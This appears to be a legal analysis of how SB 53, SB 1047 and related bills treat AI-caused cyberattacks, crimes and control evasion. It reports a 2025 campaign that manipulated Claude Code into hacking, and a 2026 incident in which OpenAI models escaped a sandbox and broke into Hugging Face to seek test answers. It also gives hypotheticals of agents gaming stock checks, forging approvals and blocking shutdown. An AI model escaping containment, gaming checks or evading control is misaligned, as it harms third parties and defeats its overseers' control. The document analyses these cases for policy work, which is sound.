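- SB 53, whose routes New York and Illinois later adopted, covers a cyberattack on any target, provided that nobody meaningfully oversees the model.
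- The FRONTIER Act covers unsupervised cyberattacks in nearly the same words as SB 53. It also adds "cyber" to its list of weapons, so a model's help to a human attacker can count.

| Target | The model attacks with no meaningful human oversight | A person attacks, following the model's precise instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | SB 1047, SB 53, FRONTIER Act | SB 1047; FRONTIER Act if the model helped with a "cyber weapon" |
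| Anything else | SB 53, FRONTIER Act | FRONTIER Act if the model helped with a "cyber weapon" |

In some attacks, the model does the hacking while a person watches closely. SB 1047 also covered these if the target was critical infrastructure, because its cyberattack item had no condition about oversight. SB 53 does not cover them.

None of the texts defines "cyberattack". In ordinary usage, the word includes a break-in that only copies data, as well as one that shuts systems down. It does not include an outage caused by a faulty software update, even if the outage costs as much as an attack would.

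### What SB 1047 meant by critical infrastructure

SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state". A power grid or a large water system would qualify, and a cloud computing company that many hospitals and banks rely on probably would too. The words "in the state" presumably excluded an attack on the Texas grid, unless it also did serious harm in California. SB 53 has no such geographical limit.

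Dropping the infrastructure condition widened the law less than it might seem from the table. SB 1047 had a separate item for crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, and breaking into other people's computers is a crime in California. If a model acting alone did $2 billion of damage to a chain of clothing shops, the attack would not have met the infrastructure condition in SB 1047's cyberattack item, but it would probably have counted under the item for crimes.

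SB 53 has no similar provision to make up for what it removed. Suppose a gang uses a model to write malicious code, and its members then carry out every step of an attack that shuts down hospitals across California. SB 1047 would have covered this if the model's instructions were precise enough. Under SB 53, the attack would not count as a cyberattack, extortion or theft, because the oversight condition applies to all three. On balance, SB 53's cyberattack route is narrower than SB 1047's.

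### The "cyber weapon" in the federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would cover some of these human-run attacks, but it doesn't define "cyber weapon" either. A broad reading would include any code built to break into a computer. A court might read the term more narrowly, because it comes at the end of a list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which suggests something capable of large-scale damage. The bill also refers to the "release" of a weapon, which fits a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, better than it fits a tool a hacker uses once against one company.

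The help must also be "not publicly available". It easily meets that condition if a model finds a previously unknown flaw and writes code to exploit it, but probably doesn't if the model rewrites a fraudulent email from a kit that criminals already trade online. Much ordinary cybercrime would therefore fall outside the federal bill, even on the broad reading of "weapon".

The bill's other change is to drop "supervision", leaving only "oversight or intervention". This probably makes no difference, since it is hard to supervise a model without overseeing it.

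### What would "no meaningful human oversight" mean?

SB 53's oversight condition applies to cyberattacks as well as the listed crimes. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the same interpretation, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* shortens this category to "autonomous cyberattack". But few attacks are completely autonomous. More often, people choose the target, let the model work for hours and approve a few steps along the way.

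An attack should still fall within the route if a person did no more than choose the target. Somebody gives nearly every model its task, so if an initial instruction counted as meaningful oversight, the route would cover only models that attacked a target nobody had given them. Most of those models would also be evading their user's control, which SB 53 lists separately. The cyberattack item would then add almost nothing to the law, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

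It is harder to say whether a person who approves only a few steps is providing meaningful oversight. A lawyer for the developer would argue that a person who understands a proposed step, and could refuse it, is overseeing the attack. The other side would reply that five approvals in a campaign of thousands of actions leave nearly all of it unwatched. Both sides could agree that clicking "approve" without reading is not meaningful oversight.

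The word "no" in SB 53 favours the developer. SB 1047's item on crimes required only that human oversight be "limited", and an attack in which people gave a handful of approvals would probably have met that condition. Wiener and his colleagues could have reused that wording but chose something stricter for SB 53. On the natural reading, an attack doesn't meet the stricter condition if a person made even a few decisions that really shaped it.

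SB 53 doesn't specify whose oversight matters, so the overseer can be the criminal. A gang that supervises its model closely may fall outside the cyberattack route, even if it does the same damage as a careless gang that falls within it.

This is a bigger problem for classifying past attacks than for planning. A developer has to consider foreseeable risks, and if its model can carry out an attack alone, somebody will foreseeably let it. The developer can't dismiss that risk on the grounds that most hackers would check on the model's progress. After an attack, though, the state has to establish what people actually did.

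### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation the company first detected in mid-September. Attackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into hacking other organisations' systems. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

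TechTalks' *How Anthropic discovered and blocked an AI-orchestrated cyber attack* (2025) reports that the operation succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did 80–90% of the work, including searching for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and collecting passwords. People stepped in at only four to six critical decision points per campaign, according to Rude Vulture's *AI Carries Out First Large-Scale State-Sponsored Cyberattack with Minimal Human Input*. The known harm was the theft of credentials and sensitive data, with no reported deaths or injuries.

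SB 53 was not yet in force, but the campaign is a good test of its wording because people were involved so little. The campaign probably doesn't meet the condition. Even if the hackers made only the critical decisions, those mattered most, so it is hard to say there was "no meaningful" intervention. The best counter-argument is to consider parts of the campaign separately. Between approvals, Claude might break into a system and search it with nobody watching, and a court could treat that as unsupervised conduct in its own right. But this argument would work for almost any attack in which the hacker took a break, so the condition would exclude very few attacks.

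Under SB 1047, the approvals would not have mattered, because Claude conducted the attacks. The campaign would have qualified under the bill's cyberattack provision for any target that was critical infrastructure in California. A large bank might well have been critical infrastructure, while a chemical manufacturer's status would have depended on what it made and who relied on it.

The FRONTIER Act's item on unsupervised attacks raises the same difficulty as SB 53. The campaign is more likely to fit the Act's weapons item, because Claude wrote code for breaking into particular systems. If such code is a "cyber weapon", the campaign could qualify even if the hackers supervised it closely.

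### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It had also confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might be storing the answers to the test, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

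The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as autonomous "end to end" and counted more than 17,000 recorded events. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the credentials.

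Damage does not seem to have been the aim of the break-in. Forlini reports that whenever the models sent a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. The break-in should still count as a cyberattack, since SB 53 refers to the conduct and not the motive. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".

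OpenAI received a warning before the attack, which complicates the question of oversight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June. Staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test didn't need to stop. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

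According to a Reuters account that Forlini cites, OpenAI did not connect the break-in at Hugging Face with its own test until after Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI could not meaningfully oversee an attack it did not know was happening. People who investigate a model's behaviour and let it continue are arguably overseeing it, but the alert came almost two weeks before the break-in. The break-in therefore meets SB 53's cyberattack route, and probably its control evasion route. It would meet the FRONTIER Act's equivalent for the same reasons.

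It probably would not have counted under SB 1047's cyberattack item. Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, but it is hard to argue that losing it would debilitate California's economy. The bill's item on crimes would have fit better.

| Incident | SB 1047 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes, for targets that were critical infrastructure | Probably not, because people made the critical decisions | Possibly, as help with a cyber weapon |
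| Hugging Face, 2026 | Probably not as a cyberattack; perhaps as a crime | Yes | Yes |

The table covers only the routes. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the financial harm as limited, so that harm was far below SB 53's dollar figure.

### Why California did not require a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe above the law's casualty or dollar figure. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the hack might meet parts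 of this test but doubt that it meets all of them.

KQED gives another reason, that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this overstates the exception. It applies only to the item on deception, and only when the developer designed the test to bring out deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking inside a sandbox. The definition of catastrophic risk has no exception for tests, so a developer must still consider what its models might do during one.

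The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, so it would probably have covered the break-in. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam has since pushed to add language on containing AI models to the bill. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

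Hugging Face's response to the attack suggests one argument for leaving help with hacking out of the route. When the company tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company had to use a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. If a law counted all help with hacking as dangerous, developers might tighten these filters and block defenders more often. This argument is weaker against a disclosure law like SB 53 than it would be against a ban.

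### What models can do without help

Models no longer need a person to guide them through a difficult attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that those two OpenAI models broke through the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public could do with them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, failed every attempt on the same network.

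The oversight condition excludes few future risks for a developer with models this capable, because an attacker could foreseeably leave the model to work alone. It is harder to tell whether the attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage.

### How much of a shutdown is property damage?

A cyberattack can be very expensive without destroying much. Factories stop, shops can't take payments and staff sit idle, but most machines work again once somebody has cleaned and restarted them. SB 53's dollar figure applies to "damage to, or loss of, property", and the law doesn't mention lost business.

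Suppose a model acting alone shuts down a supermarket chain for ten days, and the losses are as follows:

| Loss | Amount | Property damage or loss under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Money that the model steals | $150 million | Yes |
| Repairing computers and restoring destroyed data | $300 million | Yes |
| Profit lost while the shops are closed | $700 million | Unclear |
| Fall in the company's share value | $3 billion | No |

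Including lost profit raises the total from $450 million, less than half the legal threshold, to $1.15 billion, so the attack qualifies. The table uses lost profit because lost sales would exaggerate the harm. A closed supermarket saves the cost of the food it doesn't sell, and some customers will buy more when it reopens.

There is a reasonable argument for counting the lost profit. A company that can't use its computers for ten days has lost something valuable, even if it gets them back undamaged, and courts often compensate owners for the loss of use of their property. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it "liberally" in line with its purposes, and it would be odd for a law about catastrophes to count a burnt-out server but not the losses of shops that closed because they depended on it.

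The narrower reading fits the words better, though. The supermarket never had the profit it hoped to make, so that profit is hard to describe as property it lost. Insurance policies also commonly treat property damage and business interruption as separate losses. SB 1047 referred to "damage" from cyberattacks, without the word "property", so lost profit would have been much more likely to count towards its $500 million. On the narrower reading, the effective gap between the two bills' thresholds is therefore much larger than $500 million for an attack that mostly causes downtime.

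SB 53's exclusion of share values doesn't necessarily mean that the legislators meant to count every other financial loss. Shares are intangible property, so without the exclusion there would have been a strong case for counting a fall in their price. The case for counting lost profit is weaker, so there was less need to exclude it by name.

For now, developers will decide whether to count downtime when they assess their own models. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but protects statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that openly left downtime out of its estimates would probably be protected. The FRONTIER Act uses the same concept of property, so it would also leave unclear whether downtime counts.

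Stolen data is also hard to value. The owner still has the original after a thief copies it, so "loss" is an awkward word for the copying. But a secret chemical formula can become almost worthless once a competitor has it, and a court could reasonably treat that as damage to intangible property. Espionage on the scale of the 2025 campaign might therefore, in theory, cause $1 billion in damage without shutting anything down, but only if somebody could convincingly value the secrets.

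SB 53's single-incident rule makes it harder to add up the damage from a long campaign than it would have been under SB 1047. A worm that spreads from one release to 10,000 companies is probably one incident. Thirty separate break-ins over several months are harder to count as one, even if the same hackers planned them all.

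## When does an AI system's own conduct count?

SB 53's list includes two kinds of unsupervised conduct, cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. This second category is a crime-equivalence test, which only determines which harms count and doesn't make a model a criminal or let anyone prosecute one. For example, it counts 51 deaths from something like murder but not 51 from something like an honest mistake. The test is hard to apply because murders and mistakes differ mainly in what the killer was thinking, and people disagree about whether a model thinks in the relevant sense.

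| Text | Crimes that count | Condition on human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Any crime in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Only "limited" oversight, intervention or supervision |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | Any crime in New York's penal law that requires one of the same three | No meaningful intervention |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
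| FRONTIER Act | The same four | No meaningful oversight or intervention |

SB 1047's version, which AGORA reproduces, covered a very wide range of offences but left out crimes that a person can commit through ordinary carelessness. Under California Penal Code's *Section 192* (2024), on manslaughter, a driver who kills someone through an unlawful act at the wheel commits one crime if grossly negligent and a lesser one if not. SB 1047 covered only the grossly negligent version. The crime also had to be in the Penal Code. California keeps most of its drug crimes in a different code, so a model that ran a drug business by itself would have had to commit some other offence for its conduct to count.

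New York used nearly the same formula in 2025, as AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) shows. Both texts also covered soliciting a crime or helping someone else commit it. SB 53 mentions neither, but the omission probably matters little. In California, a person who knowingly helps with a murder is generally guilty of murder, so if a model recruits a stranger to plant a bomb that kills someone, its conduct would still be murder if a human did it. Soliciting a crime is a separate offence, but if nobody acts on the request, there is no harm to count.

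### What the four named crimes leave out

Arson is the clearest omission. The Judicial Council of California (2025), which writes the state's standard jury instructions, has separate instructions for arson and for unlawfully causing a fire. Neither crime is a kind of theft or assault. Vandalism and grossly negligent killing are missing too.

| What a model does with nobody overseeing it | SB 1047's item on crimes | SB 53's crime-equivalence test |
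|---|---|---|
| Deliberately burns down $2 billion of empty warehouses | Yes, as arson | No |
| Deliberately wrecks $2 billion of machinery that it has permission to operate | Yes, as vandalism | No |
| Kills 60 people through gross negligence | Yes, if 60 deaths are "mass casualties" | No |
| Deliberately burns down an occupied building and kills 60 people | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, as murder |

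The fire in the occupied building counts under SB 53 because California generally treats a killing during an arson as murder, even if the arsonist didn't mean to kill anyone.

SB 53's dollar figure covers "damage to, or loss of, property", yet none of the four crimes consists of damaging property. A thief or an extortionist takes property and usually leaves it intact. If a model destroys a refinery, causing $2 billion of damage, the damage counts if the model also kills a worker in what would be a murder, but not if nobody is hurt.

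Other routes partly close this gap. A model that breaks into the refinery's computers to cause the explosion has carried out a cyberattack, and one that gets round its operator's limits has evaded control. The gap that remains is damage a model does using access its owner gave it, without breaking any rule its owner set. Such cases are narrow but not far-fetched, because companies give agents access to valuable equipment so that the agents can run it unsupervised.

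### What would make a killing by software a murder?

A killing is murder in California only if the killer acted with malice. *Section 188* (2024) of the California Penal Code recognises two kinds. Express malice is a deliberate intention to kill. The code describes implied malice as "an abandoned and malignant heart".

The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 520. First or Second Degree Murder With Malice Aforethought* (2025), gives a more useful definition of implied malice. A person has implied malice if they intentionally do something highly likely to cause death, know that it is dangerous to human life, and do it in conscious disregard of that danger. They needn't feel hatred towards the victim. Under section 188, they also needn't have been aware of a duty to obey the law.

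Both points make the test easier to apply to software, since nobody has to show that a model hates anyone or understands the Penal Code. But someone still has to decide what it means for a model to know about a danger and disregard it. Without malice, an unlawful killing is manslaughter rather than murder, and SB 53 doesn't name manslaughter. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 580. Involuntary Manslaughter* (2025), the difference depends on whether the killer was aware of the risk to life and consciously disregarded it.

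Suppose a hospital chain puts an AI agent in charge of its medical supplies and tells it to cut spending by 10%. Nobody reviews its orders. The agent cancels the next delivery of an antibiotic for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because a cheaper supplier can deliver ten days later. The hospitals run out, and 60 patients die who would otherwise have lived. Assume a court would treat the whole shortage as a single incident.

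One way to apply the test is to look only at outward conduct. On this reading, the agent did what a murderer does, because it cancelled the order and the patients died. The reading is practical because a developer can observe what its model does much more easily than what, if anything, it knows. It also fits the statute, which refers to the model's "conduct" and not to its state of mind.

If the test for murder leaves out malice, it covers a murderer, a careless driver and a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation, because all three cause a death. "Murder" in the statute would then mean the same as "killing". Similarly, a test for theft that looks only at outward conduct would cover a model that sends someone else's money to the wrong account through a clerical error, although no one would call a human clerk a thief for that.

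The other way is to imagine a human in the agent's place and work out what that person's state of mind would have been. This human-comparison reading fits the statute better. The conduct must be such that it "would constitute the crime of murder" if a human had committed it, and no conduct constitutes murder without malice. The results depend on what the agent's records show:

| What the agent's records show | Conduct-only reading | Human-comparison reading | SB 1047's item on crimes |
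|---|---|---|---|
| It predicted the deaths and cancelled the order anyway | Counts | Counts, as murder with implied malice | Counts |
| It had every warning but never worked out that patients would die | Counts | Doesn't count, because this is manslaughter at most | Counts if a careful manager would have been grossly negligent to miss it |
| It had no warning, and a careful manager would have expected no shortage | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

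The table applies only the test for crimes and treats 60 deaths as enough for SB 1047's "mass casualties". If nobody could have foreseen any shortage, the case would also not meet SB 53's requirement that the risk be "foreseeable", whichever reading is right.

The words about a human committing the conduct seem designed to avoid requiring malice in the model itself. The law could be read more strictly, to require it, but if models have no mental states, no model could ever meet that condition, and naming the four crimes would have been pointless.

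### How much does the imaginary human know?

The human-comparison reading solves one problem but raises another, because SB 53 gives no guidance on which human to compare the agent with. Suppose the agent had processed 20,000 delivery notes that night, and one of them mentioned that no other supplier had the antibiotic in stock. A human manager with that many notes to read would almost certainly have missed it and been careless at worst, while a human who had somehow read and remembered them all would have known exactly what the cancellation meant.

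The test of a "high degree of probability" of death is also hard to apply to software that affects many people at once. If the shortage raises the risk of dying by 10 percentage points for each of 600 patients, no particular patient is likely to die because of it, but about 60 of them will, and the chance that none will is practically zero. It seems right to consider the patients together, because the murder instruction refers to danger to human life in general and not to a chosen victim.

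Human managers at hospitals also save money by closing wards and delaying equipment purchases, knowing that some patients will do worse, and prosecutors almost never charge them with murder. Someone could cite this to defend the developer. The comparison is fair for budgets in general, but weaker for a manager who has a forecast of 60 deaths in ten days, can prevent them with one order, and cancels the order to meet a target.

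### What legal scholars make of it

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch similarly used "AI crime" as shorthand for cases in which a person who did something similar would be criminally liable. They also explored whether an AI could have something like purpose or knowledge because of how it functions. If a system steers towards an outcome and adjusts its behaviour when something gets in the way, there is a case for calling that outcome its purpose, whatever is going on inside it.

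Abbott and Sarch nevertheless concluded that the law shouldn't punish AI systems, and preferred changes to civil liability and to the criminal law that applies to people. Much of their argument is about whether it makes sense to blame or punish a machine. SB 53 doesn't blame or punish machines, so those doubts matter little here, but their functional account of purpose and knowledge is still useful.

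In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, people might therefore escape responsibility by having an AI act for them. They propose that the law either treat the agent as if it had intentions or hold its conduct to an objective standard such as reasonable care.

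The human-comparison reading is a version of the first remedy. SB 1047 also used the second remedy well, because gross negligence is largely an objective standard. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 253. Union of Act and Intent* has jurors compare a person's conduct with that of "an ordinarily careful person" in the same situation. Anyone can make that comparison for the hospital agent without a theory of machine minds.

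When SB 53's drafters replaced the broad test of "any crime in the Penal Code" with four named crimes, they dropped the offences that are easiest to apply to software. Murder usually requires malice. Theft and extortion require an intent to obtain something, and theft by false pretense also requires a knowing lie. Assault is the least demanding of the four, since a person in California can commit it without meaning to hurt anyone, but it does require physical force or an attempt at it. The shorter list makes it clearer which crimes count, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a given piece of software has done the equivalent of one.

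Computer scientists Francis Rhys Ward, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Researchers could rerun the hospital agent in a simulation where it reaches its savings target whatever it does. If it then leaves the antibiotic order alone, it originally cancelled the order to reach the target. Guaranteeing the deaths instead wouldn't change its behavior, because the deaths didn't help it reach the target. By this definition, the agent intended the savings but not the deaths, which rules out express malice. Implied malice depends on whether the agent knew about the danger, which this experiment doesn't test.

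Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work, and this can serve as evidence in the way a human suspect's diary can. If an agent writes "patients will die, but this meets the target", its conduct is easy to compare with a human's. The absence of such a line is much weaker evidence, because written reasoning can omit the actual reason for a choice.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design agents that refuse to break core laws, including much of the criminal law, in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent can't follow a law against murder or fraud unless somebody has decided what counts as breaking it, so this proposal also needs a workable substitute for a guilty mind. If developers and courts agreed on one, it would also work for SB 53.

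As with the oversight condition, this uncertainty matters most after a disaster, when the developer has to decide whether it has a critical safety incident to report. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) gives the developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident. The amended RAISE Act and Illinois's law will allow 72 hours once the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. If no one lost control of the hospital agent, the developer's duty to report the 60 deaths would depend on whether a hypothetical manager had malice.

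### The same words in different states

Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk has nearly the same wording as California's and New York's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it "virtually identical" to them. But SB 53 and its copies no longer refer to a particular penal code, and the states define the named crimes differently.

The definition of assault, for example, varies by state. In California, assault is an attempt to use violent force on someone, even if nobody is hurt. In New York, it generally involves an injury, and a person can commit it by causing one recklessly. In Illinois, assault is making someone reasonably fear that they are about to be struck or hurt, and actually hurting them is a separate crime, battery.

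If the 60 patients in the hospital case survived with permanent organ damage, as the agent had predicted, there would be no murder because nobody died. The injuries probably wouldn't count in California, where it is hard to describe withholding an antibiotic as violent force. They probably would count in New York, where a human who knowingly caused them could well be guilty of assault. The Illinois definition of assault doesn't fit, because the patients never feared an attack. A judge might avoid these results by giving "assault" its everyday meaning in all three states, but California judges would find it odd to ignore their state's definition of a crime.

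The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, doesn't name a penal code either. When a federal law doesn't define a crime, courts often use the crime's generic meaning, which is the core of the definition that most states share. That would give the whole country one definition, but the hospital case would still be arguable.

### Control evasion

Under SB 53, harm can also count if it comes from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Malice and state definitions of assault don't matter in this case. The model doesn't have to help with a weapon, attack a computer or do anything like a crime, and there is no condition about human oversight.

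California legislators were worried about loss of control well before they wrote this provision. In its analysis of SB 1047, a State Assembly committee praised the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". But the bill did not list evading control as a way for harm to count, and New York's 2025 act mentioned it only as something developers had to test for.

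In the hospital case, suppose the chain requires that antibiotic stocks never fall below five days' supply. The agent discovers that the stock system counts undelivered orders, so it places large orders every evening and cancels them after the nightly check. The reports show enough stock while the hospitals run out, and 60 patients die. Under the crime-equivalence test, people would argue at length about what the agent knew. Under control evasion, the deaths count because the agent got round its user's limit and people died in the same incident.

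The definition covers an incident "involving" a model that evades control, so the harm need not result directly from the evasion. The bridge that falls because of a model's wrong load calculation doesn't count under SB 53 as described so far. But the same collapse, with the same 60 deaths, probably would count if the firm had required a second engineer to approve every calculation and the model had forged the approval to finish sooner. This route does the least to exclude accidents, so the casualty and dollar figures have to exclude most of them.

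### What counts as "evading"?

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on an internet forum, describes this route as "loss of control". That paraphrase may be too broad. SB 53 uses "evading the control" in its definition of catastrophic risk and "loss of control" in its separate list of incidents that developers must report. The law defines neither phrase, but courts usually presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words in the same law.

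Operators can lose control of a model without the model evading them. A storm might cut the network link to a chemical plant, and the model running the plant might follow its last instructions until a tank bursts. The operators would have lost control of the model, but it would not have evaded them, just as a car with failed brakes does not evade its driver. If the link were working and the model blocked a shutdown command because stopping would spoil a batch, it would have evaded them in the ordinary sense of the word.

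"Evading" therefore brings back a small part of the mental-state problem, because it suggests that the model acts in order to avoid a control. But this is easier to test, and the test doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agent knew that patients would die. Researchers could switch off the five-day rule in a copy of the hospital's system and see whether the agent still places the phantom orders. If it stops, the orders existed only to get round the rule.

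"Control" is harder to define. It surely includes a shutdown command and a technical limit such as a sandbox or a spending cap. Extending it to every instruction anyone gives the model would go too far, because a model that misread a request would then have evaded its user's control. On a sensible reading, a model that forges approval of its calculation evades control because it defeats a safeguard, but a model that merely fails to follow an instruction to have the calculation checked does not.

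The phrase "developer or user" is hard to apply when the two want different things. A model that refuses to plan a bombing because its developer trained it to refuse shouldn't count as evading the user's control. It is harder to classify a model that a user has tricked into ignoring its developer's safety rules. The model does what the user wants, but on a literal reading it may have evaded its developer's control. If every such trick counted as control evasion, the law would cover much of the human-directed hacking that SB 53's cyberattack route excludes. The better reading is that the user, rather than the model, evaded the developer's control.

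A model can also escape a criminal user's control. If a gang tells a model to copy one company's files and closely supervises the theft, but the model gets around the gang's restrictions and shuts down a hospital network, the gang's supervision no longer excludes the harm from the shutdown from the law's coverage.

### When a model works around a website's restrictions

The Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models left their sandbox, is clearly evasion. More routine behaviour is harder to classify. Suppose a developer is testing an agent with internet access, and the agent submits forms on real websites that nobody meant it to touch. When a restriction blocks it, it finds a way round instead of stopping.

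SB 53 refers to evading the developer's control, so it matters whose restriction the agent worked around. If the developer had told the agent to stay off real websites and it found a way onto one, it evaded its developer's control. An agent that got past a website's block on automated visitors evaded the website's control, which the law doesn't mention, but it might also have evaded its developer's control if the developer had told it to respect such blocks. If the developer hadn't foreseen the action and had set no limit against it, the action was unintended but not an evasion.

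A few stray forms cause far less harm than the thresholds of 51 casualties or $1 billion. But a developer that has seen its model work around restrictions would struggle to argue that the next workaround was unforeseeable. Whether the risk is catastrophic then depends largely on what the model can control. An agent that bypasses a limit on a web form may waste a few hours of an official's time, while one that bypasses restrictions when managing a hospital chain's antibiotics could kill more than 50 people.

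## What do the exclusions and causal rules remove?

Even a harm that exceeds the figure by a listed route may not count, because of SB 53's exclusions, its causal test and its single-incident rule. The earlier texts had fewer exclusions in their definitions:

| Exclusion | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, 2025 version | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly accessible information | Yes | No | Yes |
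| Lawful activity of the federal government | No | No | Yes |
| Harm done with other software, where the model contributed nothing material | Yes, in different words | No | Yes |
| Falls in the value of equity, such as shares | No | No | Yes |

SB 53 gained its exclusions late; the definition in its July 2025 draft had none. In September, the Assembly privacy committee listed the exclusions for public information, federal activity and share values among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

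### Public information

Suppose a model repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, and someone uses it to gas 60 people. SB 53 excludes this harm because the page is also available in libraries, even if it gives expert-level advice.

The information must be public "in a substantially similar form", which limits the exclusion a good deal. The facts an attacker needs may be scattered across 40 scientific papers, some of them wrong. If a model picks out the correct facts and arranges them into instructions, those instructions were not public even though each fact was. The exclusion therefore probably covers models that repeat information but not those that combine it, since 40 papers are a very different form from a set of instructions. A developer could still argue that a patient reader would have put together the same instructions.

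SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, had no such condition about form. It excluded information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". An obscure paper that only a specialist would look for might have failed that test, so a model that led a novice to it could still have caused a critical harm. SB 53 doesn't mention an ordinary person, so the same paper probably counts as public.

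The two texts also differ on whether other AI models count as public sources. Under SB 1047, information did not count as public if it was available only from other "covered" models, broadly those that cost more than $100 million to train. Information from a small free chatbot therefore did count as public. Under SB 53, no foundation model counts as a public source, whatever its size.

The exclusion applies only to information that a model outputs. If a model breaks into a hospital network on its own using a well-known software flaw, the developer can't claim the exclusion just because anyone could have read about the flaw.

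### Federal activity, other software and share prices

If the US military lawfully sends a model to attack an enemy's power grid with nobody supervising it, and the attack does $2 billion of damage, the damage does not count. It would count if a foreign government or a state agency did the same thing, or if the federal operation were unlawful. It is less clear whether damage counts if the model escapes its operators' control during a lawful mission and damages something else. The mission is a government activity, but it would be odd to describe the escape as one.

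Under a separate provision of SB 53, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, according to the text that AGORA reproduces. Unlike the exclusion, which narrows the risks that count as catastrophic, this provision limits the developer's duties.

The exclusion for other software adds little, because the main definition already requires the model to contribute materially to the harm. Suppose criminals release a worm that destroys $2 billion of data, a model working unsupervised sends the ransom notes, and nobody pays. The model has done something like extortion, but the $2 billion doesn't count because the data would have been lost anyway.

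SB 1047's exclusion depended on whether the model had contributed to the other software's "ability" to do harm. If a model only chose which 200 hospitals an old worm should attack, the worm would be no more capable than before, so the developer might have claimed the exclusion. Under SB 53 that claim would probably fail, because choosing the targets can contribute a great deal to the harm.

The equity exclusion removes only losses in the value of equity, such as the $3 billion fall in the supermarket chain's share value. If a model moves $1.2 billion of shares out of investors' accounts, the investors have lost the shares themselves, which is an ordinary loss of property.

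The equity exclusion doesn't cover a fall in the price of bonds or cryptocurrency, because that is not a loss of equity. A developer could still argue that property isn't damaged just because people will pay less for it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill puts the exclusion in its definition of "property" and California puts it in a separate section, but the effect is the same.

### How much must the model have contributed?

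SB 1047 covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model, whereas SB 53's test is "materially contribute".

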